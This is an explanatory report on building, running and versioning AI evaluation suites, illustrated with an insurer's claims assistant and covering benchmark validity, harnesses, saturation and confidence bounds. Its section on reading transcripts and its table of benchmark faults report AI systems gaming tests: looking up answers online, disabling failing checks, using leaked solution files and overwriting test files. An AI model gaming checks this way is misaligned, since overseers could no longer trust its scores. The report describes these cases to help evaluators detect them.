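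Writing new tasks means sampling from all the tasks the test could have included, and a convenient sample can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The insurer's equivalent would be the training department's folder of example claims, which are all legible and each involve only one kind of damage. A random sample of last year's claims would be better. Better still, the insurer could draw a fixed number of claims at random from each channel and season, so that scans and storm nights are sure to appear, and then weight the results to match the normal mix.

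A language model could write a thousand insurance claims for the suite overnight, but Bean and colleagues warn that such synthetic examples, which were used to enlarge 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed, may be unrepresentative. A model's letters are likely to be clearer than those of a customer whose kitchen has just flooded. Synthetic claims are more useful as variations, such as the same leak reported in five different wordings, because language models can be sensitive to small changes of phrasing.

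Each task also needs what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, meaning that a system should be able to solve it if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Shortcuts violate this condition, as when an old claim file contains a clerk's note that a plumber went out the same day, which gives away the answer. So do impossible tasks, such as recognising that a claim was urgent when the only sign was something the customer said on the telephone that isn't in the file. Zhu and colleagues recommend building an automatic solver to show that each task can be completed. For the insurer, a simpler check is to give an experienced handler exactly what the assistant will see and ask for a decision.

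### A baseline

A score of 93% is hard to judge without knowing how others score on the same cases. Human performance is often the most useful comparison, but the Network points out that this baseline must itself be statistically sound, so testing two clerks on 40 claims on a quiet afternoon would not be enough. The clerks who now sort the insurer's post should work through the same claims as the assistant, with the same information and at their usual pace.

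Human baselines are expensive, and many test-makers omit them. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the articles they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. Its self-assessment against Zhu and colleagues' checklist lists the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. The paper compares the agents with the published models they try to improve, and with a simple search that only adjusts the models' settings.

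Simple baselines of this kind are worth adding even when there is a human baseline. The insurer could test a program that marks a claim urgent whenever it contains a word such as "fire", "flood" or "gas". If that program finds 90% of the urgent claims, the assistant's 93% is much less impressive. The insurer should also score a system that returns nothing, because if that system passes, the test is broken.

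### The grader

The Network wants evaluators to justify any use of automatic grading, whether by a program or by another model, because it pushes tests towards tasks that are easy for a machine to score. A program can count the words in a draft letter, but it cannot tell whether a worried customer would understand the letter. When there is a definite right answer, though, a rule is usually cheaper to run and more consistent than a model's judgement.

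Even simple scoring rules can pass wrong answers. A program that passes any answer containing the correct category would accept "not urgent" as a match for "urgent", and it would always pass an assistant that answered "urgent or ordinary". The checklist by Zhu and colleagues includes both missed negations and answers that list every possibility. The insurer can avoid these errors by making the assistant choose from a fixed list and comparing its whole answer with the label.

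Grading drafts takes judgement. If a language model grades them, the Network recommends giving it a detailed rubric, with written criteria for each level of quality, and comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. Evaluators can also use several model judges and measure how far they agree, although judges built on similar models may share blind spots. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking that a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same work twice, and that the system being tested cannot manipulate the judge into passing it.

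The check needs some bad drafts. If only one draft in 200 promises payment too early, a random sample of 100 will often contain none, and the model judge could agree with the handlers on every draft without being tested on the error that matters. The insurer should add drafts with deliberate faults, then count separately how many bad drafts the judge passes and how many good ones it rejects. The handlers will also disagree among themselves, and the judge is unlikely to agree with them more often than they agree with one another.

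### Identical conditions or suitable ones

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including which items and settings to use, how to word the prompts and how to score the answers. The Network, following NIST, names three principles for designing one: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the cost should be reasonable.

Testing two models with the same instructions can favour the model the instructions were written for. Suppose the insurer compares models A and B using instructions that its engineers wrote for A, and A finds 93% of urgent claims and B finds 90%. The engineers then spend a week adapting the instructions to each model, after which A finds 94% and B finds 96%. But if they had adapted the instructions only for B, its lead might have come only from their extra work.

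The Network resolves part of this by treating how answers are graded separately from how they are produced. The same graders should apply the same criteria to every model's answers. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the question. An insurer that wants to swap models without changing its instructions should keep the instructions constant in the test. If it wants to know which model could serve it best, it should adapt the instructions to each model, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. It would then be sensible to give each model the same engineering time and practice claims, and to report results from before and after the instructions are adapted. The problem largely disappears for the release decision, because the test should use exactly the one configuration that is up for release.

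Several settings are easy to overlook. Evaluators can usually adjust how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning generally improves results but costs more. Hosting companies may run the same model with different limits on input length, or store its parameters at lower precision to save memory. Safeguards may be on or off. The Network asks evaluators to record all of this. It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators settle and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

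### Elicitation on practice tasks

Before the final run, evaluators adjust the instructions and settings to bring out the ability they are testing, a step called elicitation. A test without elicitation may seriously underestimate a model, but if evaluators do too much of it on the same tasks, they fit their prompt to the peculiarities of the test and overestimate the model.

The remedy is to practise on one set of tasks and report results on another. Neglecting this is, in the Network's view, among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests a split into three sets with no items in common:

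- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

An evaluator with 600 items might therefore use 5 to explore, 450 to tune and 145 for the final score. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the practice sets usually matters more. For a release decision, it makes sense to size the evaluation set first. The level of confidence R1 requires determines how many urgent claims that set must contain, and the engineers can practise on the rest. They should also keep related claims in the same set. If a burst main flooded 30 houses in one street and half of those claims are in the tuning set, the other half are no longer a fair test.

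The Network uses "elicitation" both for finding the most a model can do and for measuring its typical performance. The aim in the second case is a set-up that reflects how people will use the system. For the claims assistant, elicitation is the engineers' ordinary work of improving the instructions. Once they finish, they freeze the configuration, and the final test measures the performance the handlers will get.

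### Running, reading and repairing

The Network recommends starting with small runs to check that the software works and the results look plausible. Existing software such as Inspect or Moonshot can query the model, handle errors and keep logs, which reduces the risk of mistakes in evaluators' own code. Evaluators should keep every input and output, including the model judge's, and label each run by its purpose so that no one later mistakes a trial run's score for the final one.

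Evaluators then read the transcripts, the full records of what the system received, did and answered. A low score may come from misread instructions, a wrongly formatted answer or a refusal, and a high score may come from a loophole. Systems have looked up benchmark answers online, disabled the checks they were failing and found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can use a model to search large numbers of transcripts for such behaviour, but they have to compare its findings with those of human readers, as they would for any other grader.

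The Network tells evaluators to look particularly at failed runs and odd outputs. They should also read a sample of the successes. If they read only failures, they will find and fix the tasks that were unfairly hard, which raises the score, but leave the unfairly easy ones in the test. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for strange patterns. Consistent failure on easy tasks may mean those tasks are impossible, and success only on the hard ones may point to a shortcut.

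When evaluators find a fault, they record it, decide which parts to rerun and note what they changed. Correcting a wrong label is harmless if they apply the correction to every system. But if the engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions after reading its mistakes on the evaluation set, that set has become practice material, and they need new claims for the final test.

### How well existing tests are built

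Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed them down by keyword, automatic screening and human review. A team of 29 experts then examined the 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Nearly all had a weakness. Most articles (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and in 12.3%, all the items came from easily available data. Only 16.0% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended construct.

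These judgements are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers examined each of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. It counts faults but doesn't measure their effect on scores, so a benchmark with a vague definition might still rank models correctly.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect. They compiled their checklist from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, known problems and their own experience, then applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, and seven had faults in outcome validity, the researchers' term for whether a pass from the grader reliably shows success. All ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives the clearest cases and CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that the researchers repaired as a demonstration.

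| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Serve customers | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Write software features | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
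| WebArena | Use websites | The grader accepts irrelevant additions and some empty replies | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld, browser part | Operate a web browser | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | Exploit security flaws | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores overstated by 32.5 points |

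The benchmark τ-bench included requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and success was defined as leaving the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore got the same mark on these requests as one that understood the ticket rules. On the benchmark, a do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%.

The 38% for τ-bench and the 100% for SWE-Lancer are scores that an empty or cheating agent could get, and an honest agent's published result may be far less inflated. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from the work of real agents, so they are better evidence that faults distorted actual results. Even small faults can change rankings when systems have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with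 incorrect repairs. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The researchers chose these benchmarks for their popularity, and the makers may have repaired some of them since 2025. For a buyer, a benchmark's fame is little guarantee of its quality. There is less evidence that following a checklist produces better tests in general. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that it improved CVE-Bench, but that is one benchmark, and Bean and colleagues did not test their own recommendations this way.

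### Matching a system's abilities to a job

Even a sound benchmark gives a single score for a mixture of tasks, and the insurer's mixture will be different. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to address this by describing both systems and jobs in terms of the same 18 general capabilities. These fall into four families: memory, control of attention and action, understanding of objects and space, and social communication.

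A language model first rates existing benchmark items for how much of each capability they demand, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level only a small minority of people would reach). The researchers use the items a system solves and fails to estimate the highest level it can handle in each capability. People who do the job then rate how important each capability is for each of their duties. Finally, the researchers combine the importance ratings with the capability estimates, so that a system scores well if it is strong in the capabilities that matter most for the work.

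The researchers profiled six AI systems and collected weights from 410 employees in six occupational fields. The employees judge only their own work, so they don't have to guess what an unfamiliar AI system can do. The profiles and weights can also be updated separately, so the insurer's handlers would not need to fill in the questionnaire again when a new model appears.

Having a language model rate the difficulty of items that will measure language models is somewhat circular. Prunty and colleagues answer that the rating model only applies criteria that people wrote. A more practical limit is that the weights are relative. They show that reading comprehension matters more than spatial reasoning for a claims handler, but not how much reading comprehension is enough. A system could get the highest suitability score of the six and still be unable to do the job. The researchers also found that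 different workplace activities relied on largely the same core capabilities, so the ranking of systems may change little from one job to the next.

They therefore offer the method as a way to find candidates for a pilot, and the insurer could use it to narrow ten models to three. Their argument about predictability applies more widely. They would rather deploy a weaker system that fails on identifiable kinds of task than a stronger one that fails at random, because people can plan for predictable failures. The insurer, for example, could send barely legible scans straight to a handler.

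### Planning the whole assessment with TEVV-Athlon

AI 800-2 is about one kind of test. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, about designing an entire assessment. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it describes a four-stage method that starts from an organisation's own objectives and is meant to work for any type of AI system. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the stages:

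1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states what it wants to find out and arranges the evaluation around that.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it carries out the tests.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for its decision.

The product of the method, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, is a set of events and tools that produce data on blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a notice from an American university, describes blocks as targeted measurement domains. For the claims assistant, the blocks could be finding urgent claims, protecting customers' data and saving handlers' time. The events could include a run through past claims and a trial week in the department, and the tools could include a grading program and a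 questionnaire for handlers. One event may supply data on several blocks, since a trial week would reveal both missed emergencies and time saved.

According to Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, the NIST draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. NIST warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target, and therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including testing in real conditions. Marks thinks companies will still be tempted to turn the framework into a checklist and ask only whether a system has "passed TEVV".

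Because of this freedom, two insurers that follow the method could measure different things in different ways, leaving a customer or regulator unable to compare their results. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

### Two tests for the claims assistant

For R1, the insurer draws household claims from the past year and removes anything added after each claim arrived, such as a clerk's note or a repair bill. The handlers label the claims as the specification requires. The engineers get some for practice, and a colleague outside the project keeps the rest until the configuration is final.

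The assistant then sorts those claims with its normal tools and instructions, and a program compares each category with the label. If the assistant returns no category for an urgent claim, the program counts a miss, even though a handler will eventually see the claim. Leaving such claims out of the score would reward the assistant for not categorizing hard ones. The evaluation set also includes ordinary claims, to reveal false alarms. The clerks and the keyword program sort the same claims for comparison.

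R2 is harder to test because the failure should be rare, so the insurer needs many more conversations. It also cannot put real customers' data at risk to find out whether the assistant leaks it. The engineers can copy the policy database, replace every customer with an invented one and change the names in the test claims to match. The copy should be as large as the original and contain as many similar names and addresses. If it held only 50 customers, the search tool would have few chances to confuse two people called Smith in the same street.

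Because R2 counts whole conversations, each test claim needs follow-up letters from the customer. A language model can write these, provided that handlers read some of the exchanges and find them realistic. The customers' real follow-up letters are unsuitable because they respond to what a handler wrote at the time, not to the assistant's draft. The model should behave like an ordinary customer and not try to extract data.

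A program searches each draft for names, addresses and policy numbers that belong to anyone else in the database. It will raise false alarms, for example when a customer writes about a neighbour's burst pipe and the draft repeats the neighbour's name. It will also miss disclosures that contain none of these details, such as a remark that the family upstairs claimed for the same leak last month. A model judge can look for these once the insurer has tested it on drafts with planted disclosures. The filter for other customers' policy numbers stays on, but the engineers should log how often it is triggered. An assistant that wrote no drafts would meet R2 perfectly, so only conversations with usable drafts should count towards the total.

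## How suites and their results are versioned

The insurer will repeat its tests whenever the supplier releases a new model or the engineers rewrite the instructions. Suppose the assistant finds 97% of urgent claims in March and 94% in September. The managers can tell whether the assistant got worse only if the test stayed the same or someone recorded what changed. The insurer therefore needs to number each version of the suite and, for every run, record everything that produced the score.

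### What to record for each run

The specification already identifies the assistant, but the run record should repeat those details in case someone has changed a setting since. The record also has to cover the parts of the test itself.

| Item | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Version of the claim set, with an identifier and a label for each claim |
| Grader | Version of the scoring program; for a model judge, its name, dated version and full prompt |
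| Harness | Version of the software that passes claims to the assistant and stores its answers, and what it does when a conversation gets too long |
| Model | Name, dated version and hosting company |
| Instructions | Full text, including any worked examples |
| Tools | Search tool and policy database, with their versions and contents |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how far chance affects the choice of words), reasoning effort, attempts per claim |
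| Limits | Time, number of steps, and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) |
| Date | Day of the run, because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same |

Small changes in how a question is presented can change a score a lot. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, gave five models the same school science questions in two common formats. One format lists the possible answers with letters, and the other leaves them out and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with the list and 50.1% without it. Falcon-7B did better without the list, at 40.2% against 25.9%, so the format also changed the gap between the two models. These are small, old models, and current ones are probably less sensitive.

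The scoring formula also affects the result. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. According to Biderman and colleagues, the average over all questions differs by several percentage points from the average of the 57 subject scores, and evaluators often don't report which method they used.

A model's name without its date is also too vague. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. Its *Results* page lists two releases of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash separately. The September 2026 release scored 72.9% on the second ARC-AGI test, and the October release scored 78.1%.

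If the insurer also keeps every answer, as the Network recommends, it can repair some comparisons later without running the assistant again.

### Version numbers in practice

Biderman and colleagues maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. It gives each task a version number, separate from the program's own, and prints that number beside the score. The maintainers raise the number when a change, such as a fix to a scoring bug, could alter the results. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, also lets task developers assign version numbers. Its log for each run contains the task's version, the model and its settings, the installed software packages and the exact state of the source code.

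Many benchmarks now carry a version number in their names. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the tests in OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, including Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, BenchCAD 2.1 Core and Automation Bench 1.0.6. The digits have no agreed meaning, so a reader can't tell from them whether scores from Automation Bench 1.0.5 and 1.0.6 are comparable. The insurer can give its own digits a meaning by raising the first number when scores stop being comparable and the second for any other change. Readers could then compare scores from versions 2.0 and 2.3 with each other, but not with scores from version 3.0.

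Readers who overlook the version can misjudge progress. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on it in early September 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Just after that result, the firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and it had reached version 5.0.1 by November. Mowshowitz puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 in late November, but the one-point difference doesn't measure how much the models differ because the index had changed.

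### When old and new scores can be compared

The insurer repeats the test to measure how a new model or new instructions affect the assistant. Changing the claims, labels, grader, scoring formula or running conditions changes the test itself. If the insurer changes the assistant and the test together, it can't tell which change affected the score.

The insurer can correct for some changes to a test without running the assistant again. If it deletes 20 faulty claims, it can recalculate the old score from the claims that remain. If it replaces the grader, it can apply the new one to the stored answers. But if it adds claims or changes the harness, it has to run the same systems on the old and new versions of the suite, because the assistant has never answered under the new conditions.

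Suppose the 97% in March came from version 1 of the suite, and the insurer then replaced last year's claims with more recent ones to make version 2. The same assistant, unchanged, scored 94% on version 2 in September. A candidate with a newer model scores 96% on version 2. The candidate is two points better than the current assistant on the same claims, even though its score is one point below the March figure. Whether the two-point difference is more than chance depends on how many urgent claims the set contains.

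Another system might lose more than three points on version 2, so it would be a mistake to add three points back to every score. The keyword program, for example, could drop ten points because recent customers wrote "soaked" where earlier ones wrote "flood". The insurer can run the clerks, the keyword program and both assistants on the two versions to see whether the gap is similar for all of them. If it isn't, no single conversion will work, and the old series of scores should end with version 1.

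The link shows that the assistant did not deteriorate, but the lower score still counts. R1 requires 95%, and if the recent claims are closer to the department's current work, 94% is the better estimate of how the assistant performs now, so it no longer meets R1.

A link is possible only while the old system still runs. Biderman and colleagues describe how the developers of the first Llama model had to copy scores for two Google models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from technical reports because outsiders couldn't run those models. Suppliers also withdraw hosted models, so the insurer should do the overlapping runs before its supplier switches off the old model.

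### Why the harness belongs in the version

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC-AGI series, shows how much a harness can change a score. An agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it earns less for solving a game in more actions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting part of it. On the public games,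 the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether to test models under identical conditions or under conditions suited to each model. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores come from a standard set-up without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

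Two months later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's maker. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored far higher with the adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the best standard run.

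News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW, which had made the comparison in its launch coverage, later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, with both scores from the same harness. The improvement is still very large.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. The harness also affects the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. On ARC Prize's general list, which shows the adapter scores for OpenAI's model, Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and ranks behind GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer who knew only that the models had been tested on "ARC-AGI-3" could not tell which was ahead. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions separately and labels each result with its harness.

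The same problem could affect the insurer's test for R2, which uses conversations of several letters. If the test harness cut off early letters that the department's software keeps, the assistant might confuse customers more or less often than in real use. For a release test, the insurer should handle the conversation history with the software the department will use.

### How tests wear out

A benchmark with fixed tasks gradually loses its value as systems improve and the tasks circulate. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorised the expected repair can pass a test that rejects other correct repairs, so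 a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. Models have clearly improved, but the 60-point difference doesn't measure by how much, because the questions also changed.

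Saturation is clearest in the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize lists ten entries between June and November 2026 that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their scores on that test can't be used to choose among them. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, one of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 35%, while others came close to 100%.

A replacement can also fix weaknesses in the earlier test. Only two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. This is much better evidence that ordinary people can do the puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 added interaction to test whether agents can explore and plan. About 500 people played its games to provide a human baseline.

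ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for only a short time. The winning score in ARC Prize's yearly contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. Each test in the series measures something partly different from the one before, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's lower score of 35%, compared with its 98.5%, doesn't mean the model got worse.

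Saturation is mainly a problem for ranking. The insurer built its fixed set for R3 hoping that the assistant would pass every claim. Even after a perfect score, rerunning the set after each change can reveal that new instructions have broken something that used to work. But a pass on a leaked or wrongly graded test may mean little.

### What published results leave out

A buyer who wants to compare suppliers' scores needs the run record behind each one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined how much of this information is public. They combined almost 102,000 reported results, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, into one database that records exactly what each score measures and who reported it. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

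The researchers then checked for the minimum information needed to repeat a test. For ordinary benchmarks, this was only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agent benchmarks, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. The evaluation plan and run limits were always missing for agent benchmarks.

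In 180 cases, a developer and an independent evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic fields, while the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% on average. Such overlap is rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

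The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of the disagreements may be noise. The database draws on leaderboards and logs, so it may miss settings that a developer reported only in an appendix. Some hosted models don't let users choose a temperature. On the other hand, the minimum is very low. It leaves out hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices, so even a complete entry wouldn't guarantee an exact repeat.

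Published scores can also change after release. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company had altered five figures. The model's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Such a change may be an honest correction, because configurations and grading often shift in the last hours before a launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to explain what changed when they revise a figure. The insurer can keep superseded results on record, as it does with superseded acceptance criteria.

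### Secret tasks and outside checks

Keeping tasks secret stops developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had access to τ-bench's tasks and grader, so they could show that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on part of it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified likewise depended on access to the tests, but because those problems are public, models could also see them in training.

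ARC Prize keeps some of its task sets more secret than others. Anyone can try the public tasks, but the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* says that scores on them are self-reported and that ARC Prize can't verify them. The yearly contest uses a private set and runs without internet access. Models that only run on their makers' servers can't take that test, so ARC Prize tests them on a semi-private set, which is less secure because the tasks have to pass through the makers' computers. For verified scores, ARC Prize hides the tasks but documents its method, which a panel of academics checks.

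The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness suggests that publishing the method is very useful even when the tasks stay hidden. OpenAI's engineers could find the discarded reasoning because they could study the official harness and run it on public games, without needing the hidden ones. But an open harness wouldn't reveal a wrong label on a hidden task, so an independent reviewer has to read the tasks to find one. A test-maker can let a few reviewers do so in confidence, and can publish old tasks once it has replaced them.

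The insurer can't publish real claims because they contain customers' data. It can let an auditor read a sample on its premises, and it can share its labelling rules and scoring program more freely. Keeping the claims secret from the supplier is harder, because every test run sends them to the supplier's servers. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the claims or training on them, and the insurer should set aside some claims that no model has received, to use in its next release decision.

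## What a score can show: sampling error, repeated runs and pass marks

Suppose the insurer freezes the assistant's configuration and runs the final test for R1. The evaluation set contains 400 urgent claims, and the assistant marks 388 of them (97%) as urgent, above the 95% that R1 requires. But the managers need to know how the assistant will perform on next year's claims, and a different 400 would have produced a somewhat different score.

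### Claims in the test and claims still to come

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives these two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Evaluators often report a single percentage without saying which they mean.

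*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed set as the target when comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a closed collection, and the wider population when the problems represent other tasks of the same kind. R1 is about the wider population, because the insurer already knows which of last year's claims were urgent.

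The choice affects the margin of error. A score can miss the generalised accuracy because the test happened to contain easy or hard claims, and because the assistant may answer the same claim differently on another day. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats a benchmark score as an estimate with these two layers of chance. For n claims with k runs each, the variance of the score is

B/n + W/(nk)

where B measures how much the chance of success differs between claims and W measures the inconsistency on a single claim. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true value. For benchmark accuracy only W/(nk) counts, because a repeat of the test would use the same claims.

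At 97% accuracy, B and W add up to 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.0291. If each is half of that, one run of 400 claims has a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. Running the same claims five times reduces it to 0.66, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.60. The insurer could reach 0.60 by running 800 claims once each, although labelling new claims costs more than rerunning old ones.

### What a mixed model adds

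Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating accuracy on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). The simple average is the share of correct answers, with a margin calculated from the spread of the results. What they call a regression-free method averages several answers to each question, then averages across questions. They set both against a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, which estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form, a model of this kind is

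ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − d

where P is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. The idea of putting ability and difficulty on one scale comes from item response theory, a method of analysing tests that *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) also applies to language models. The GLMM treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve whose width it estimates from the data. This lets it make predictions about questions outside the test.

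The methods gave nearly the same accuracy estimates but different margins of error. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the simple average gave needlessly wide margins for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. For generalised accuracy, its margins were valid but still the widest. The regression-free margins were narrower, and the GLMM's were the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For those pairs, a buyer could say which model had done better on GPQA-Diamond, but not which was better at science questions of that kind.

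The GLMM also separates B, the variation between questions, from W, the variation between runs on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the argument task, the questions were closer in difficulty and the answers to each were less consistent. Extra questions would therefore improve the precision of the table score more than extra runs would, while extra runs would help relatively more on the argument task.

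These gains depend on assumptions that evaluators can only partly check, such as the shape of the difficulty curve. The difficulty estimates for single questions may also be unreliable. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate them well, and Keller and colleagues had 22. The insurer has one assistant and a few comparisons, so it would have little data for fitting a GLMM. For R1, the insurer can count the urgent claims found and calculate a lower bound.

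### The lower bound for R1

R1 requires the test to show at least 95% with 95% confidence. The insurer therefore needs the lowest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with its result, and that rate must be 95% or more. The one-sided Wilson bound gives an approximate answer:

L = [p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of urgent claims and z is 1.645, the value for one-sided 95% confidence.

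| Urgent claims found | Score | Lower bound | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 of 400 | 97% | 95.3% | Met |
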